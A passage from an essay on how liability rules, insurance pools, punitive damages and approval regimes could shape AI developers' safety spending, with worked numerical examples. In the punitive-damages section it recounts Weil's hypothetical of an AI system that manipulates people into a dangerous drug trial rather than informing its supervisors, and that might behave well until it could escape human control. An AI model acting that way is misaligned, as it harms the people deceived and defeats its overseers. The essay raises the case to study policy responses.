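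APIL, which represents injury lawyers, wants victims to have a legal right to this data. If nobody discloses it, APIL wants the law to presume that the car was driving itself. Courts could similarly presume that an AI agent caused a loss if the company running it kept no record of what the agent did. Companies would then have a reason to keep records that might count against them.

Britain has no evidence yet on whether recourse makes manufacturers more careful. The 2018 Act covers only vehicles on an official list, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* says the government has not published one. HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that a 2024 Act will replace the list with an authorisation system but keep insurers' direct liability to victims.

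Recourse also depends on whom the law holds liable. A British insurer can recover money from the people it insures over missed updates or banned software changes, but it can recover from anyone else only if they were already liable to the victim. If the law shields an AI developer from a claim, a fund with the same right of recourse couldn't recover the money from that developer.

### Dividing a $10 billion loss into layers

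Recourse is less useful for the largest accidents, because the developer may not have enough money to reimburse whoever paid the victims. Lawmakers could instead decide in advance who pays for each part of the loss.

Take the earlier example, in which a developer can spend $60 million a year to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose the developer must pay the first $2 billion itself, an industry pool pays the next $5 billion, and the government pays the last $3 billion. The developer's saving from the programme depends on how the pool and the government charge for their shares:

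| Charges for the upper layers | Saving on the developer's $2 billion | Saving on the pool levy | Saving on the government's charge | Total yearly saving | Does the developer spend $60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pool levy, no government charge | $20 million | None | None | $20 million | No |
| Risk-based pool levy, no government charge | $20 million | $50 million | None | $70 million | Yes |
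| Risk-based charges for both | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million | $100 million | Yes |

Victims receive the full $10 billion in every row. If the developer runs the programme, the pool's expected payout falls by 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so a fully risk-based levy falls by the same amount.

The developer in this example runs the programme even without the government's charge, but the charge could still matter for other measures. Suppose one would limit the damage from an accident to $7 billion without making an accident any rarer. At a 2% yearly risk, that would be worth $60 million a year to society. Without the charge, it would save the developer nothing, because taxpayers cover everything above $7 billion.

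The table also assumes that the pool can measure risk perfectly. If its inspectors detect only half of the improvement, they will cut the levy by $25 million instead of $50 million. Without a government charge, the developer will then save $45 million in total, which is less than the programme costs, so it won't run the programme. The inspectors would have to detect more than 80% of the improvement for the developer to run it.

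If the government also charged by risk and relied on the same inspectors, those inspectors would need to detect only a little more than 50%. Charging for the backstop therefore matters most when inspections are poor, which seems likely for AI.

Inspectors can also credit a developer with improvements it hasn't made. If a developer spent $5 million on documents that convinced inspectors it had halved its risk, it would save $50 million on the pool levy without making anyone safer. The pool would do better to test the models itself than to rely on what developers write about them.

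### How much the developer should keep

With a retention, the developer pays part of any loss itself, so it saves money by becoming safer even if no one else notices the improvement. But the retention would have to be very large to make up for poor inspections. If the pool detected half of the improvement and the government charged nothing, the developer would have to bear more than $5 billion of the loss for the programme to be worthwhile.

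A start-up with $50 million couldn't pay even a $2 billion retention. Lawmakers could make developers set the money aside before they release a model, although this would keep many small companies out of the market. Lawmakers would also need to stop developers from insuring the retention at a flat premium. Otherwise, a developer would no longer save $20 million on its own $2 billion by reducing the risk of harm.

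Making a developer pay more doesn't always increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other companies that build products on it. Making the provider liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces what the companies invest. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of accidents.

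The provider might also pass the cost of its liability on to customers through higher fees. That wouldn't necessarily remove its incentive to prevent accidents, since a provider with fewer accidents would have lower costs and could keep the savings or charge less than its competitors. Higher fees would also discourage some risky uses of the model. A contract that makes customers pay for the provider's accidents removes more of the incentive, because the provider's costs then stay the same however safe its model is.

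### Losing protection after gross negligence

Lawmakers can also protect a developer from most of a loss unless the developer was grossly negligent, meaning that its care fell far below a reasonable standard. An example of gross negligence would be releasing a model after the developer's own tests showed that the model would help almost anyone attack a power grid.

Trout's list of insurers' tools against moral hazard includes refusing to pay claims after gross negligence. But if the developer can't pay either, a refusal leaves the victims uncompensated. It would be better for the pool and the government to pay the victims, then recover the money from the developer.

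Suppose the pool charges a flat levy, the government charges nothing, and courts would treat skipping the $60 million programme as gross negligence. A developer that runs the programme expects to pay $20 million a year for accidents, or 1% of its $2 billion retention. If it skips the programme and has enough assets, it expects to pay $200 million, or 2% of the whole $10 billion. Running the programme cuts its expected payments by $180 million, which is more than the $60 million cost, so the developer runs it.

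This threat can work even if recovery is unreliable. The developer would still run the programme if the pool and the government expected to prove gross negligence in more than a quarter of cases. But with $4 billion or less in assets, the developer would have too little to lose for the threat to work, even if they could always prove gross negligence.

A developer that was merely careless would keep its protection, so this rule mainly prevents the worst conduct. It could also discourage developers from looking for dangers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that a company's own tests can help victims prove that it knew about a risk, which may expose it to much larger damages.

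Liability can even reward a riskier way of releasing a model. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs can show that a hacker used it. If anyone can download the model, victims will find it harder to prove which model the hacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to make its model downloadable, even though this makes misuse harder to stop. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court could find the choice of release unreasonable.

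Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer causes harm and didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it, or didn't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, executives and directors could also be personally liable if the company had no independent investigators. Few executives could pay for a catastrophe, but the risk of losing their own wealth would give them a strong incentive even if the company had little left to lose.

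### Extra damages for smaller accidents

For disasters too large for anyone to pay for, Gabriel Weil's punitive damages would charge developers when a smaller accident revealed the danger.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining instead of telling its supervisors. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries, but Weil would add more because the accident reveals the system's willingness to deceive. A more capable system with the same willingness might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that the aim is to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect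 to cause.

Punitive damages for smaller accidents work only if those accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion for one accident. With 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion, but with only 10, they could cover one costing up to $200 billion. Weil accepts that punitive damages probably wouldn't deter developers from taking the most extreme risks if warnings were that rare. Warnings might be rarest for the systems best at hiding what they are doing.

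Developers could also prevent warning accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a developer has ten warning accidents a year and pays an extra $100 million for each. Training its model to avoid the misconduct behind the five most noticeable accidents would save it $500 million, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could be a problem and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the larger risk. A developer would then pay little extra for an accident if preventing it wouldn't help prevent a catastrophe.

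That is the right incentive, but it makes the courts' job even harder because they would also have to estimate how much each kind of precaution affects both the small accidents and the catastrophe.

Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, give the general idea some theoretical support. They model products that can act partly on their own, such as self-driving cars, and that might cause extreme harm their maker couldn't fully pay for. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society by discouraging them from giving their products too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research. But when the research is aimed at extreme risks, no level of liability leads to the ideal outcome, and regulations limiting those risks can do better. So punitive damages might be better at slowing risky deployment than at getting developers to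 study the worst dangers.

### Insurance fees for risks nobody could pay for

Trout's 2024 proposal would instead charge developers before any accident, so it wouldn't matter that nobody could collect damages after a disaster. Developers that train models above a certain computing threshold would have to buy government insurance, paying a fee for each training run based on the expected harm. If experts thought a model had a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be about $1 billion. If the chance fell to 0.05%, the fee would fall by $500 million.

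Trout contrasts this with the fees the US government charged nuclear operators for covering their liability. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, then survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it was. The survey would encourage honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the others to call a risk high, but 25% do, those who called it high would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to be honest.

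Developers would still want to understate their risks. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and making sure most respondents are independent experts. Developers might also agree to understate one another's risks, so the government would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

A survey that rewards honesty can still produce inaccurate estimates if most experts overlook the same danger. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. It seems especially uncertain for disasters so rare that nobody can check the experts' predictions.

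The fee might also share the weakness of the nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. One sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. If the answers determined everyone's fee, a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by training a safer one. To reward safety, the survey would also have to assess each developer's precautions, which would bring back much of the difficulty of inspection.

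Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund. Weil also thinks liability can't solve this problem and suggests prizes and subsidies. Under Trout's plan, the government would add the most money to projects that attract several contributors, which rewards research that several developers find useful. This method is called quadratic funding. Under its standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while a project that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

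### Making competitors pay what a developer can't

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that other leading developers pay whatever a bankrupt developer can't. The idea comes from state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover claims against a failed insurer. Unlike in the nuclear industry's pool, the developer responsible would have to use up its own money first.

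Suppose a developer with $8 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm. Its competitors would owe victims the other $92 billion. A precaution that lowered the yearly risk of such harm by one percentage point would save the developer an expected $80 million a year and its competitors $920 million.

The developer's own incentive would therefore be no stronger than under ordinary bankruptcy law, so the proposal depends on competitors using their much larger stake to make the developer safer. Friedman suggests that they could share safety research, require outside audits or form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done despite competing for clients. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. But competitors would need a way to enforce the agreements, and a developer close to winning the race might be the least willing to join.

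Friedman argues that making the developer pay until it has nothing left would limit moral hazard, because its assets would work like a very large retention. But bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or put a dangerous model in the hands of a less careful owner. Competitors could instead start paying before the developer runs out of money, and treat their payments as a loan to it. That would keep the company running, but the developer would have less incentive to avoid the accident if it might never repay the loan.

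Competitors would contribute according to how risky they are, so a safer company should owe less when another company fails. But the suggested measures of risk are computing power, model size and AI revenue, so a careful developer with many customers could owe more than a reckless one with few. The formula would mostly reward companies for being small unless it also included safety tests.

A large enough disaster could also bankrupt the competitors, or scare investors away from all of them just when payment was due. As Friedman acknowledges, developers would have little to fear from shared liability if courts rarely held anyone liable.

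### Where damages can't deter

Ramakrishnan gives an example that shows how little even a large threat of damages can achieve. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without a safety programme, the chance is 2%. It can choose among three programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
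|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The costs and probabilities come from Ramakrishnan, and the last two columns follow from them. Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the basic programme costs it the least, but the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society.

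Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the stronger programmes, because it might owe nothing if a court found it had taken reasonable care. This is true of the advanced programme, because if courts accepted it as reasonable care, the developer's total cost would fall to $50 million, less than the basic programme's $60 million. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the developer has only $5 billion to lose.

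A regulator could bar the developer from releasing the model without the comprehensive programme. The developer would then have to spend the $200 million or give up the profits from the release. This threat can work even if the developer couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, because the regulator acts before one happens.

The case for acting early is even stronger after a developer has already caused a ruinous accident. Suppose it has $5 billion, expects to owe $20 billion, and could rush out a model with a 10% chance of earning $30 billion. If the model succeeds, the shareholders keep $15 billion after paying the damages. If it fails, they lose nothing more, because they were going to lose the company anyway. Ramakrishnan warns that liability could encourage such gambles while a lawsuit is under way. The threat of another lawsuit probably wouldn't stop the release, but a regulator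 could.

Damages also leave out some of the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cause a slowdown that, in the worst case, costs the economy several trillion dollars. Most people who lost work or business in the slowdown would have no claim against the developer. Weil notes that if a developer publishes information that helps competitors catch up and rush out dangerous models, victims could sue those competitors but not the developer that published it. Governments that build their own AI may be immune from lawsuits.

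### What safety rules should require

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much lawmakers should rely on safety rules. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to an article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that gave liability a supporting role. Weil thinks liability deals most directly with the problem that developers impose risks on others. Regulators don't yet know how to make advanced AI safe, so a developer might follow all their rules and still cause a disaster.

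Ramakrishnan made a similar point in 2024, writing that detailed rules might be premature, but by 2026 thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and liability could no longer be the main safeguard. The 2026 article calls for laws that make developers investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

That answers part of Weil's objection. A regulator can require a developer to test a model, report the results and let outsiders repeat the tests, even if the regulator doesn't know the best way to make the model safe. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes more knowledge. Weil accepts that an approval system like the one for new medicines might be necessary if accidents that serve as warnings prove rare.

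Approval would have drawbacks too. A cautious regulator could delay a medical model that would save many lives, and the people who died waiting would be much less visible than victims of an accident. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. It would make sense to require approval only for models that could cause far more harm than their developers could pay for, and to rely mainly on liability and insurance for the rest.

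An approved developer should still be liable for the harm it causes, so that it has a financial reason to fix dangers the regulator missed. In the layered example, a regulator could require the $60 million programme, and the developer would then run it even if the pool charged a flat levy. A risk-based levy would still give the developer a reason to look for precautions the regulator hadn't thought of.
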